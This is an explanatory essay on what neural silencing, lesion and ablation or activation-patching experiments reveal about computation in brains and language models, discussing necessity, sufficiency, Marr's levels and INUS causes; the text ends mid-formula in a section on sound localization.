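# Neural silencing, necessity and the explanation of computation

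## What silencing experiments measure and what explaining a computation requires

Neural silencing temporarily suppresses activity in a chosen group of neurons, using light, drugs, cooling or engineered receptors. Neuroscientists use it to learn whether a behavior depends on those neurons. When an animal does worse at a task while the neurons are silent, they call the neurons necessary for the task, meaning necessary only under the conditions they tested. Lesions, which permanently remove or destroy a piece of brain, are an older way to get the same kind of result. Researchers who study artificial neural networks do something similar when they disable one component of a language model and measure what the model can no longer do.

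To explain a computation, a researcher must also know which quantities the system represents, what it does to them and in what order. Scientists in both fields disagree about how much of this they can learn from a silencing experiment.

### A silencing experiment from start to finish

*Contributions of Distinct Auditory Cortical Inhibitory Neuron Types* tested whether mice need their auditory cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that handles sound, to detect a tone in background noise. In these mice, one class of inhibitory neurons (cells that quiet their neighbors) carried a light-sensitive channel, so blue light made them fire and shut down the cortex around them. The researchers trained the mice to report whether a tone was present and implanted optical fibers to light the auditory cortex in both hemispheres. On a random 25% of trials in each session, the laser came on with the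 sound and stayed on until 100 milliseconds after the sound ended. The other trials, with the laser off, served as the control. The mice detected tones less well on the laser trials. After the experiment, the researchers examined the brain tissue to check the fibers' placement.

The quantity at the end of all this is a difference between two success rates:

effect = P(correct | laser off) − P(correct | laser on)

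Because trials are randomly assigned to receive the laser, the difference is a causal effect of the laser. It may not be an effect of the missing neural activity, since a mouse may see the light and light also warms tissue. To control for the mice seeing the laser, *Contextual gating of whisker-evoked responses by frontal cortex supports flexible decision making* used a blue masking light throughout each session, so that the mice could not tell the silenced trials by sight. *Rule-based modulation of a sensorimotor transformation across cortical areas* used sham sessions that were identical except that the experimenters blocked the light's path. Another control is to silence a different area. *Peripersonal encoding of forelimb proprioception in the mouse somatosensory cortex* compared silencing the forelimb, hindlimb and whisker areas of cortex in mice that had to tell which direction a forelimb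 had moved. Only silencing the forelimb area changed their performance.

Silencing areas at different times can show differences between two areas that both count as necessary for a task. The mice in *Fully autonomous mouse behavioral and optogenetic experiments in home-cage* felt for a pole with their whiskers, waited, and then licked left or right depending on the pole's position. Silencing the whisker cortex hurt performance mainly when done while the pole was there to feel, and only on trials where the pole pressed strongly on the whiskers, which fits a failure to detect it. Silencing a motor area at the front of the brain had its main effect during the wait, and biased the mice's choices toward the silenced side.

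### Other ways to silence, and their limits

The methods differ most in how quickly they silence neurons and how long the effect lasts. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) compares them for the auditory cortex. Lesions are permanent. Drugs take effect within minutes and can last for days. Cooling takes several minutes to work, and the neurons can need up to an hour to recover. In chemogenetics, the neurons carry an engineered receptor, and a drug that activates it changes their firing over minutes to hours. Optogenetics, which uses light, works within milliseconds. Speed matters because brains adapt. After a lesion, an animal may relearn the task, find other cues or recruit other circuits, so the size of the deficit depends on when the experimenter measures it. Lesions can also damage fibers that pass through the area, and connected regions may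 degenerate. Brief silencing mostly avoids these problems but may leave some of the target active.

With every method, experimenters must also choose between missing part of the target and silencing some of its neighbors. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, measured how far silencing with light spreads in mouse cortex. With the more effective methods, a weak laser cut the firing of the main excitatory neurons by more than 80% within 0.4 millimeters of the beam's center. But the silencing spread over about a millimeter, even though blue light falls to half its intensity only 0.135 millimeters to the side. Cortical neurons excite one another, so when some go quiet, their neighbors lose input and go quiet too. When the light ended, the neurons typically fired above their normal rate for a while. Experimenters can reduce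 this rebound by fading the laser out, but a statement such as "we silenced area X for 300 milliseconds" is always an approximation of both the area affected and the duration.

### Marr's levels and three questions

Neuroscientists usually base their view of what an explanation should contain on the work of David Marr, a vision researcher. In his book *Vision* (1982), he argued that one has to describe an information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the algorithm (the sequence of operations on represented quantities that turns inputs into outputs), and the physical implementation. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* set out his own example, a cash register. The problem is addition, with its rules (adding zero changes nothing, and the order of the numbers does not matter). The algorithm is to add the rightmost digits first and carry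 when their sum exceeds 9. The implementation is wires and transistors.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. A register can add 27 and 15 digit by digit, carrying the 1, or it can start at 27 and count up fifteen times. Either procedure could run on brass gears or transistors. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) had earlier listed four levels, including a separate one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms, and called them "nearly independent".

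Suppose an investigator who doesn't know how the register works inside cuts one wire, which happens to be the one that takes the carry from the units column to the tens column. The register now gives 32 for 27 plus 15, but still gives 36 for 21 plus 15. Of the hundred possible pairs of units digits, 55 need no carry, so accuracy on random sums falls from 100% to 55%. A loose power lead that blanked the display on 45% of sums would also reduce accuracy to 55%.

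Three questions about the wire come apart here:

- Is the part involved? That is, does changing it change the behavior? The fall to 55% settles this.
- What operation does it perform? The accuracy figure cannot separate the carry wire from the power lead. The errors themselves can: with the carry wire cut, every wrong answer is short by ten, and wrong answers appear only when the units digits add up to more than nine. An investigator who already has the idea of carrying will see what this means.
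- How do the operations combine? Someone who knows that one part adds digits and another passes on a one still has to work out the order of the steps and what feeds into what. Only then does the investigator have the algorithm.

A part is causally relevant if it is involved, and its computational role is the operation it performs. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues used Marr's levels of analysis to argue that knowing how to change a system is different from understanding it.

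A recent mouse experiment has the same structure as the register with the cut wire. In *Somatosensory cortex shapes perceptual decision bias via the superior colliculus*, Nam, Shin and colleagues (2026) silenced the touch cortex while mice detected touches on their whiskers. Silencing it on the side of the brain opposite the touch, which mainly receives the signal, made the mice need a stronger touch before they reported one, while silencing it on the other side made them report weaker touches. The analysis traced both effects to a shift in bias, the animal's readiness to report a touch, and not to a change in sensitivity, its ability to tell touch from no touch. The first effect therefore doesn't show that the mice felt less, although it would seem to if considered alone.

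Some invented numbers show how accuracy can hide this distinction. Let half the trials contain a touch, and let a mouse report 85% of the real touches (hits) and also report a touch on 15% of the empty trials (false alarms). It is right 85% of the time. The standard measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a bell curve, and here d′ is about 2.1. Silencing might now produce either of these mice:

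| | Hits | False alarms | Correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before silencing | 85% | 15% | 85% | 2.1 |
| Silenced, less sensitive | 65% | 35% | 65% | 0.8 |
| Silenced, more reluctant to report | 31% | 0.5% | 65% | 2.1 |

An experimenter who recorded only the percentage correct would see the same twenty-point fall in both mice. In one mouse the cortex was supplying information about the touch, while the other still receives that information but silencing has changed how the animal uses it.

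### The counterpart in language models

The same questions arise for language models, where researchers can read and overwrite every internal number. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and update the vectors layer by layer. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Components pass information to each other by reading from this stream and adding their output to it.

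The components are of two main kinds. Attention heads move information between positions: for each position, a head computes how much weight to give to the others and brings over a weighted mix of what they hold. MLP blocks (short for multi-layer perceptron) work on one position at a time and transform what is there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the stream after layer L as a sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

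h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

Here h_0 is the vector for the input token, Attn_1 is the combined output of the first layer's attention heads, and MLP_1 is the output of that layer's MLP block. Because these terms are added together, a researcher can replace one, let the later layers recompute from the altered stream, and measure how the output changes.

Such a replacement is called an ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds. Zero ablation, the most similar to silencing, sets the component's output to zero. The rest of the network may never have received a zero there, so the output can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the component's job. (Similarly, Slonina and colleagues note that it is unclear how connected brain areas interpret the activity that remains during silencing.) Mean ablation uses the component's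 average output over many inputs. This is usually closer to normal, but the average may be unlike any normal output. For example, if the normal outputs are spread evenly around a circle, their mean is the center, which is not on the circle. Resampling ablation uses the component's output on a different input from the same task. This value is realistic, but the researcher has to construct suitable pairs of inputs. Different ablations can lead researchers to different conclusions about which components matter.

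Activation patching uses such pairs to copy an internal activation from one run of the network into another. Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Poland is". The researcher runs the model on each prompt and stores all the activations, then reruns the France prompt while replacing one head's output with its output from the Poland run. The measure might be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Warsaw". If this difference is 5 in the normal run and 1 in the patched run, the patch has an effect of 4, and the researcher calls the head necessary for the answer. Copying the head's output from the France run into the Poland run tests whether that output is enough to bring "Paris" back.

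This comparison is better controlled than any that can be made in an animal. A mouse goes through each trial only once, with the laser on or off, so the experimenter has to compare averages. With a model, the experimenter can run the same prompt twice, with and without the patch. The patch also gives the later layers the output the head would have produced for Poland, whereas a laser only removes activity.

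Researchers who repeat such tests across a whole model can assemble a circuit, a subset of its components and connections that they hold responsible for a behavior. They treat the heads and MLP blocks as nodes of a graph, draw an edge wherever one component uses another's output, and look for a small part of the graph that accounts for the behavior. Bayat Makou and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task.

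The induction circuit is a well-understood example. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model with this circuit predicts C. Barez and colleagues describe how it works in a two-layer model with no MLP blocks. One head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C holds information about the B before it. At the second B, an induction head attends to the position that holds information about a preceding B, which is the position of C, and the model predicts C. Ablation experiments gave evidence that induction heads matter for learning from the prompt. Explaining what each head does, and how the induction head depends on the earlier one, also required analyzing what the heads read and write.

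When studying a patch of cortex or a behavior of a large model, researchers often show that a part is necessary long before they can explain the computation. Does that result establish whether the part is involved, what operation it performs, or how the operations combine?

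## What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean in an experiment

In logic, "necessary" and "sufficient" describe the two halves of an if-then statement. "If Nellie is an elephant, then she has a trunk" means that being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, and that having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* calls the standard theory, these two claims are equivalent, and a single trunkless elephant would refute both. The theory is not about causes. "If you touch me, I'll scream" implies that the scream is a necessary condition of the touch, although the scream depends on the touch and not the other way round.

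Neuroscientists use "necessary" and "sufficient" for the results of two kinds of experiment, and neither result implies the other. Silencing or lesioning a part is a loss-of-function test, which can show that the part is necessary for a behavior. Activating the part is a gain-of-function test, and if the behavior appears, researchers call the part sufficient.

*The command neuron concept* (Kupfermann and Weiss, 1978) used the pair of tests to define a command neuron. Biologists had been applying the term to almost any cell whose stimulation set off a behavior. Kupfermann and Weiss proposed reserving it for neurons that pass a three-step test: recording how the neuron fires when a stimulus evokes the behavior, removing the neuron and showing that the stimulus no longer evokes the behavior, then firing the neuron in its normal pattern and showing that the complete behavior occurs. They had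 been studying a giant neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia* that looked like an ideal candidate. In *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons* (1990), they recalled that stimulating it never evoked a behavior and only altered activity already under way.

Necessity in this sense comes in degrees. A mouse whose accuracy falls from 85% to 65% under silencing still gets most trials right. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causal inference, defined two probabilities that capture this, and an ecology paper, *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system*, sets them out. Let X be 1 when the part is working and 0 when it is silent, and let Y be 1 when the animal succeeds:

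PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

Here Y₀ is the outcome the same trial would have had with the part silent, and Y₁ the outcome with the part working. PN, the probability of necessity, is the share of normal successes that would have been failures without the part. PS, the probability of sufficiency, is the share of failures under silencing that would have been successes with it. If the experimenter picks the silenced trials at random, and silencing never turns a wrong answer into a right one, the two success rates are enough to calculate both. PN is (0.85 − 0.65) / 0.85, or about 0.24, and PS is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. The mouse needed the area for roughly a quarter of its correct answers. (PS describes giving back the area's normal activity. Driving the neurons with a laser is a different experiment and could give a different answer.)

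### Two neurons and two wirings

Suppose two neurons, A and B, both connect to the cells that produce a behavior. In one animal the behavior occurs when either neuron is active, and in another only when both are. In the silencing tests, a stimulus makes both neurons fire. In the activation tests, there is no stimulus and both neurons start out inactive.

| Test | A OR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| Silence A | Behavior remains | Behavior lost |
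| Silence B | Behavior remains | Behavior lost |
| Silence both | Behavior lost | Behavior lost |
| Activate A | Behavior evoked | Nothing |
| Activate B | Behavior evoked | Nothing |
| Activate both | Behavior evoked | Behavior evoked |
| Verdict on each neuron | Sufficient, not necessary | Necessary, not sufficient |

The OR animal shows redundancy, meaning that any one of several parts can do the job. An experimenter who silences A and sees no change would be wrong to conclude that A plays no role. Silencing both neurons would reveal the mistake, which is easy with only two, but twenty neurons form more than a million groups to test.

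The escape reflex of fish looks like a real case of OR. A startled fish bends into a C and kicks away, and a pair of large brainstem neurons, the Mauthner cells, can trigger this movement. Lacoste, Schoppik and colleagues (2015), in *A convergent and essential interneuron pathway for Mauthner cell mediated escapes*, call the cell's firing sufficient for escapes with a short delay. But *C Starts with Mauthner Cells and Without* reports work by Tsunehiko Kohashi and Yoichi Oda on similar cells that also trigger escapes. Those escapes start a little later, but once they were under way the researchers could not tell them from Mauthner-triggered ones. The Mauthner cell may still matter more than this suggests. Hecker, Schulze and colleagues (2020) note that destroying it has repeatedly failed to abolish all rapid escapes, but they also tracked the state of its giant axon (the fiber that carries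 its signals) long after destroying the cell body. If the axon still works, the experimenter has not fully removed the neuron.

In language models, activation patching allows both tests on the same pair of prompts. Patching activations from the altered prompt into the normal run can break the behavior, and patching in the other direction can restore it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes these as tests of what is "necessary to maintain" a behavior and "sufficient to restore" it, and uses the AND and OR cases to show that the two tests can identify different parts. When parts are patched one at a time, breaking finds both inputs of an AND but neither input of an OR, while restoring finds both inputs of an OR but neither input of an AND. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third case,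 the ADDER, in which the inputs sum and both tests detect each one. Most automated circuit searches rely on breaking, so they tend to miss part of any OR. Chen and colleagues therefore run both kinds of search and compare the results. In their experiments, ORs typically joined backup routes for the same function, and ANDs often joined routes for different functions.

Restoration experiments can also mislead, because a component may be important to a behavior even if restoring it alone does not bring the behavior back. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output alone brings the answer back, but restoring the head's output alone does not, because only the neuron's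 output already contains the result of everything upstream.

### Necessary and sufficient in the circumstances

The table holds only for the starting conditions described above it. If the OR animal has already lost B to an injury, silencing A abolishes the behavior, so A becomes necessary. If alertness keeps B firing all the time in the AND animal, activating A evokes the behavior, so A becomes sufficient. In both animals the wiring is the same and only the state of B has changed.

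Work on the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus involved in memory, shows how far verdicts on a real brain area can move. Denny, Lebois and Ramirez (2017), in *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, compare experiments that differ in how many cells, and which cells, the researchers manipulated:

| Manipulation of the dentate gyrus | Effect on memory |
|---|---|
| Lesion it or silence it broadly | Often impairs learning but not recall |
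| Silence about 6–9% of cells, chosen because they were active during learning | Impairs both |
| Silence a similar share of randomly active cells | Does not impair memory in the same way |
| Activate most of it | Impairs both learning and recall |
| Activate about 4–6% of cells, chosen because they were active during learning | Brings out the behavior that goes with the memory |

Someone who knew only about the broad silencing might conclude that recall does not need the dentate gyrus, and never try activating it. Denny and colleagues do not think these results conflict. They would ask under what conditions the dentate gyrus is necessary, rather than whether it is necessary.

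In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie analysed causes whose effects depend on circumstances in this way. His example is a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. It was also not sufficient, since the fire needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. But the short circuit and those conditions were sufficient together, and the conditions would not have started the fire without the short circuit. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

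In his formal version, A is an INUS condition of a result P when, for some X and some Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X stands for the cause's partners and Y for the other routes to the same result. Neither wiring in the two-neuron table fits this exactly, because A has no partner in A OR B and there is no other route in A AND B. Mackie calls the cause in such cases "at least" an INUS condition. With a third neuron, A can have both a partner and an alternative route, as when the behavior occurs if (A AND B) OR C is true. Silencing A then changes nothing if C is already active, and activating A does nothing if B is quiet. A can therefore fail both tests and still be the reason the behavior occurred on an occasion when A and B fired and C did not.

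Mackie's rough summary is that the cause on such an occasion was necessary and sufficient "in the circumstances". He also pointed out that a causal question presupposes a background, which he called the causal field. Someone who asks "What causes influenza?" may want to know what separates people who catch it from people who don't, or why only some of the people exposed to the virus fall ill. A silencing experiment on trained, alert mice also has a causal field, so it can only reveal what makes a difference among such mice.

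Nachev, Rees and Frackowiak (2019), in *Lost in translation*, think that INUS conditions are the normal case in brains. They note that in large artificial networks, performance degrades gradually as more units are disabled, and no unit stands out as critical. This is a good reason to distrust searches for one necessary part, but it does not mean that the parts are interchangeable. In the dentate gyrus, for example, silencing a few percent of the cells had an effect when those cells had been active during learning.

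### The dispute over the phrase

Nature's *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018) puts the number of papers that use the phrase at some 3,500 a year. Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018) prompted the editorial with *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, in which they regard the usual practice as a logical fallacy. In a definition, a necessary and sufficient condition is met by everything the term covers and by nothing else. Four equal sides and four equal angles are necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square, because all squares have them and every polygon that has them is a square. An experimental result doesn't establish this equivalence. Biologists often call the gene *eyeless* necessary and sufficient for a fruit fly's retina to develop. It is necessary, but other genes have to be working as well, so the presence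 of *eyeless* doesn't guarantee that a retina will form.

The Yoshiharas believe that this does real damage, because so few cells pass both tests that biologists have come to doubt that command neurons exist. The Neurocritic (2018), in *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons*, reports that they call this a "witch hunt" and count only three cells that pass, one each in the lobster, *Aplysia* and the fruit fly. The Mauthner cell is among those that fail. The Yoshiharas propose saying "indispensable and inducing" instead, but would prefer that researchers spell out the limits of each experiment and use no stock phrase.

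Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that the criticism treats "necessary and sufficient" as a definition, when geneticists use the phrase as shorthand for two experimental results. A loss-of-function mutation in the gene stops a process, and a gain-of-function mutation makes the process happen to excess, or at an unusual time or place. Some genes produce only one of these results, and some produce both. No biologist takes "sufficient" to mean that nothing else is required, or thinks that a gene alone in a test tube of water would do anything.

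The dispute over word choice is merely verbal. "Indispensable" is as conditional as "necessary", because a neuron that is indispensable in one animal can be redundant in another with one more working pathway. "Inducing" is slightly better than "sufficient" because it does not imply that the neurons need no help. Slonina and colleagues, in their review of silencing in auditory cortex, use both new words alongside "sufficiency". Anderson and Sternberg also accept qualified claims, so the two sides would accept much the same sentence in a results section. They also agree that a failure to show necessity does not make a part unimportant, because other parts may be compensating.

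Loose wording can still lead people to claim more than their evidence supports. Bernard (2020), in *On Fallacies in Neuroscience*, describes a paper from a prominent journal in which removing a gene increased cell death after a brain injury. The title called the gene's protein "neuroprotective", which suggests that supplying more of it would save cells. The reviewers and editor accepted the claim, although the researchers had only removed the gene and nobody had done the gain-of-function test of adding more protein.

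The Yoshiharas' point about populations of neurons is substantive, not just about wording, and Anderson and Sternberg concede part of it. A geneticist removes and adds the same gene, but a neuroscientist usually silences and activates a whole population that shares a genetic marker, and different cells in it may produce the two results. Suppose that in the earlier wiring, (A AND B) OR C, A and C carry the marker but B does not, and the natural stimulus excites A and B but not C.

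| | A | C | A and C together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence during the natural stimulus | Behavior lost | No change | Behavior lost |
| Activate with no stimulus | Nothing | Behavior evoked | Behavior evoked |

The population passes both tests, but no single neuron in it passes both. Someone who recorded from C expecting to find the signal that normally starts the behavior would be studying a cell that plays no part when the natural stimulus triggers that behavior.

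Anderson and Sternberg accept that only tests on single neurons can rule this out, and that such tests are rare outside small animals such as worms and fly larvae. Even the pair of neurons that controls feeding in fruit flies leaves some doubt, since activating one of the two might start feeding while stopping it might require silencing both. They propose writing "necessary and also sufficient, as a population". This wording is accurate but doesn't help identify which cells did what. Kupfermann and Weiss had already allowed for groups that pass the tests when no single member does, which they called command systems.

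### Fuel and accelerator

The Yoshiharas also argue that a necessary part may have only a trivial, indirect role. In their example, as Anderson and Sternberg recount it, an animal that loses the neurons controlling its legs might stop fighting because it has become less energetic. Anderson and Sternberg respond with a distinction from biology between permissive and instructive parts. A permissive part must be working for a process to occur, but more of it does not enhance the process. A car needs fuel to move, for example, but a full tank makes it go no faster than half a tank. The accelerator is instructive because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. The gearbox is also instructive, since it changes the car's power in steps.

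In Anderson and Sternberg's example, a car doesn't run if it loses its fuel, its accelerator or its gearbox. They conclude that only gain-of-function tests can tell instructive parts from permissive ones. This is right when the loss is complete, so silencing neurons completely cannot show whether they steer a behavior or merely keep the animal able to perform it. But their example suggests that a partial loss can also tell the parts apart. Halving the fuel in the tank doesn't change the car's speed, while easing off the accelerator slows it down. Partial silencing can therefore sometimes serve the same purpose as activation, provided that the experimenter can control how much activity is left.

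Activation experiments can also fail to separate permissive from instructive causes. Some biologists also call a part permissive when it only triggers a process whose course the cells have already set. By that standard, a neuron that triggers a fixed escape movement is permissive, but it would pass Anderson and Sternberg's test as instructive because activating it evokes the whole behavior. Philosophers of biology have not settled how to draw the distinction. *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (2019) proposes a measure from information theory, but Brett Calcott, in *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, doubts that it captures what biologists are interested in.

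Changing a behavior in a direction predicted beforehand is more informative than evoking it. Slonina and colleagues describe an example in monkeys that sorted sounds into categories. Electrical stimulation in one area of auditory cortex biased the monkeys toward the choice associated with the sound frequency that the stimulated cells responded to most strongly, but stimulation in a neighboring area did not. If the first area only kept the monkeys awake or willing to respond, stimulating different sites within it probably would not push their choices in opposite directions.

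### Conditions and processes

In The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, Grace Lindsay argues that the problem with "sufficient" is more than wording, because sufficiency is "always a conditional claim". Suppose researchers report that a structure in the brainstem is sufficient for a mouse's cries. Everyone understands that the mouse also needs vocal cords and lungs, but it also needs the circuits between that structure and the throat to be in a suitable state. Neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits respond, help set that state, and the experimenter usually measures neither the chemicals nor the circuits. A large set of conditions is jointly sufficient for the behavior, no single one is sufficient by itself, and neuroscientists almost never know the full set.

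Suppose two laboratories study the AND animal. One tests alert animals, in which B happens to be firing, and finds that activating A is sufficient. The other tests drowsy animals and finds that it is not. Lindsay considers it a problem that slightly different experiments can lead to different conclusions, but it is a problem only when the conclusions leave out the conditions. With the conditions included, the two results are consistent. Together they show that A needs a partner that is active in alert animals, which neither result shows alone.

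Lindsay traces the habit to treating a behavior as a thing with a list of requirements. She would treat it as a process that results from many parts interacting over time, and aim for a model that reproduces both the behavior and how interventions change it. The formula (A AND B) OR C is a small model of this kind. It predicts the effect of silencing or activating any combination of the three neurons, whatever the others are doing, while "necessary" and "sufficient" each describe one result in one state. Lindsay does not want fewer silencing experiments, and Anderson and Sternberg, who call such tests "a critical first step, not a solution", are closer to her view than the dispute over the phrase suggests.

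## The argument that causal involvement does not reveal an algorithm

Suppose that in a silencing experiment the light silences the intended neurons and no others, the controls work, and the researchers state the conditions under which the neurons were necessary. Krakauer and colleagues argue that the researchers still don't know how the animal does the task. They accept neural interventions, including silencing, as tests of causality, but reject the belief that tests of necessity and sufficiency can explain behavior by themselves. In their view, understanding comes from behavioral work.

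### The argument step by step

They make their case mostly through examples. Set out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. To explain how a brain produces a behavior, one has to know the rules that produce it, meaning the operations involved and how they combine.
2. Silencing and activation experiments show how to change a behavior, and someone can know how to change a behavior without knowing the rules that produce it.
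3. The same behavior can come from different mechanisms, so knowing that a part is involved leaves several sets of rules possible.
4. Verbs such as "mediates" and "underlies", which researchers often use to report these experiments, restate the causal result and supply no rules.
5. Therefore, results about necessity and sufficiency don't explain a behavior on their own.

To support the claim about changing a behavior, Krakauer and colleagues suggest imagining having to program a robot to produce that behavior. Knowing which neurons switch it on and off may not help much. Simulated birds, for example, flock realistically when they follow a few simple rules, one of which is to steer toward the average heading of their neighbors. An investigator could stop a real bird from flocking by covering its eyes. This would show that flocking depends on sight, but not what the bird does with what it sees.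 Krakauer and colleagues also cite a study in which lesions and other neuroscience methods failed to recover the known design of a microprocessor.

Krakauer and colleagues say that different mechanisms can produce the same behavior, which is called degeneracy. They add that one circuit can take part in several behaviors.

Verbs such as "regulates", "supports" and "plays a role in" are what the philosopher Carl Craver calls filler terms, words that stand in for an explanation nobody has yet. Krakauer and colleagues list about twenty of them. One can test such a verb by replacing it with a description of the experiment. "The auditory cortex mediates tone detection" becomes "mice detect tones less well when the auditory cortex is silenced", without any loss of meaning.

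Not every verb on the list is empty in this way. To say that neurons "encode" a quantity is to claim that they carry information about it. A silencing experiment can't show this, so a researcher who writes "encodes" after one is overclaiming. Researchers can also choose vague verbs out of caution. Sullivan (2016), in *Optogenetics, Pluralism and Progress*, points out that researchers who delete a gene often write only that it "plays some role" in a behavior, because an animal that grew up without the gene may differ from a normal one in many other ways. This wording is honest, but it explains no more than the bolder verbs do.

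### What experimenters do and what they say

Alex Gomez-Marin, one of Krakauer's co-authors, had examined the wording more closely a few months earlier. His paper *Causal circuit explanations of behavior* (2016) separates what experimenters do, what they say and what they mean. In his example, an experimenter activates a circuit in a cat's brain and the cat chases a mouse. The experimenter says that the circuit is sufficient for chasing, and means that the circuit explains the chase. But everything else that the chase requires was already in place. According to Gomez-Marin, the experiment showed that activating the circuit is "sufficient for us" to see the behavior again, which is a fact about what the experimenter had to add.

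He makes the same complaint about necessity, but it doesn't work as well here. He writes that the experimenter can say only that removing the circuit was necessary for us to block the chase. But silencing the circuit was sufficient to block the chase, not necessary, since shutting a door might have blocked it too. The result is also a fact about the cat, because its chasing depended on the circuit under those conditions. His analysis therefore weakens claims of sufficiency more than claims of necessity.

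Gomez-Marin's broader point still holds. Turning circuits on and off tells us mainly whether a behavior occurs and little about how it is organized. A cat chasing a mouse keeps correcting its path as the mouse turns, so what it sees and how it moves continually affect each other. He would rather researchers build models that produce behavior, then test them by disturbing the animal and seeing what it corrects for.

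The psychologist Richard Gregory had warned against a related mistake decades earlier in *The brain as an engineering problem* (Gregory, 1961), which compared the brain to a radio. Removing a resistor from a radio may make the radio howl, but it would be silly to conclude that the resistor's function was to suppress howling. The howl is what the rest of the radio does without the resistor, and working out what the resistor did requires knowing how the radio works.

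This worry differs from the one about rival algorithms. Gregory described the mistake of naming a part after the fault that appears without it. If an animal always goes left when an area is silenced, calling the area a "right-choosing center" makes this mistake, since the leftward habit may belong to the parts that still work. In the same chapter, Gregory complained that "entelechy" and "élan vital", names for a supposed life force, "do not help us to understand" and tend to discourage further inquiry. Filler verbs have the same problem when researchers treat them as the end of the investigation.

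### Two ways to choose the side with more clicks

An invented experiment shows how the argument works when the algorithms are simple enough to write down. An animal hears three clicks, each of which comes at random from a speaker on its left or its right. It gets a reward for going to the side that had more clicks. Consider two animals:

- The counter counts all the clicks and goes to the side with more.
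- The follower goes to the side of the first click and ignores the rest.

The first click is on the majority side in six of the eight possible sequences of three clicks, so the follower is right 75% of the time. A perfect counter would always be right, but suppose this one guesses on the half of trials when it isn't paying attention. It gets half of those trials right and all of the others, which also comes to 75%.

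Now the experimenter silences a relay, a group of neurons that passes the clicks from both ears to the rest of the brain. Neither animal hears anything useful, so both guess and fall to 50% correct. The relay is necessary in both animals, and the deficit is the same size. Someone programming a robot to do the task could not tell from this result which of the two rules to give it.

The sequence right, left, left is more useful. The correct answer is left. The counter goes left whenever it is paying attention, and the follower always goes right.

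| Trials | Relay | Counter correct | Follower correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sequences | Working | 75% | 75% |
| All sequences | Silenced | 50% | 50% |
| Right, left, left | Working | 75% | 0% |
| Right, left, left | Silenced | 50% | 50% |

On this sequence, silencing the relay makes the counter worse and the follower better. But the animals already differ when the relay is working, because the experimenter chose a sequence on which the two rules give different answers. The experimenter didn't need the laser to find that difference.

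The choice of click sequence depends on which rules the experimenter has thought of. After right, left, left, an animal that counts clicks and one that follows the last click would both go left, so the experimenter couldn't tell which rule the animal was using. After left, left, right, the animal that counts would go left and the one that follows the last click would go right. Real click tasks use much longer sequences, and researchers fit mathematical models to the animal's choices to estimate how it uses each click.

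A single silencing result can also fit several accounts of a real brain area. *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* (Mace, 2025) discusses experiments on the dentate gyrus by Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory. The researchers tagged the cells that were active while a mouse explored one box, then reactivated those cells while shocking the mouse in a different box. When the mouse went back to the first box, where it had never been shocked, it froze in fear. The researchers concluded that the tagged cells stored the memory of the first box.

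Mace counts at least six functions that fit the results. The cells might store the whole memory or only part of it. They might hold an index to a memory stored in the cortex, keep similar memories apart, or complete a memory from a fragment. Or they might only adjust the activity of another structure that does one of these things. Storing a memory and holding an index to one stored elsewhere are incompatible, yet the mouse would freeze in either case.

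Changing the task narrowed the list, as it did with the clicks. Mace describes an experiment by Bernier and colleagues, who silenced the dentate gyrus after mice had learned to fear a box. The mice could still recall their fear of that box, as often happens when researchers silence the dentate gyrus broadly. But when placed in a new box that was similar but harmless, mice with the dentate gyrus silenced froze more than controls. This fits a failure to tell the two boxes apart, which an experimenter who tested only the original box would have missed.

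### Owls and gerbils

Krakauer and colleagues take their main example of degeneracy from hearing. A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left, and an animal can use the difference to locate the sound in the dark. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm for doing this. Fibers from the two ears run to a row of neurons, and each neuron fires most when signals from both ears arrive together. The fibers differ in length, so they delay the signals by different amounts. A neuron fires most when

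d_R − d_L = t_L − t_R

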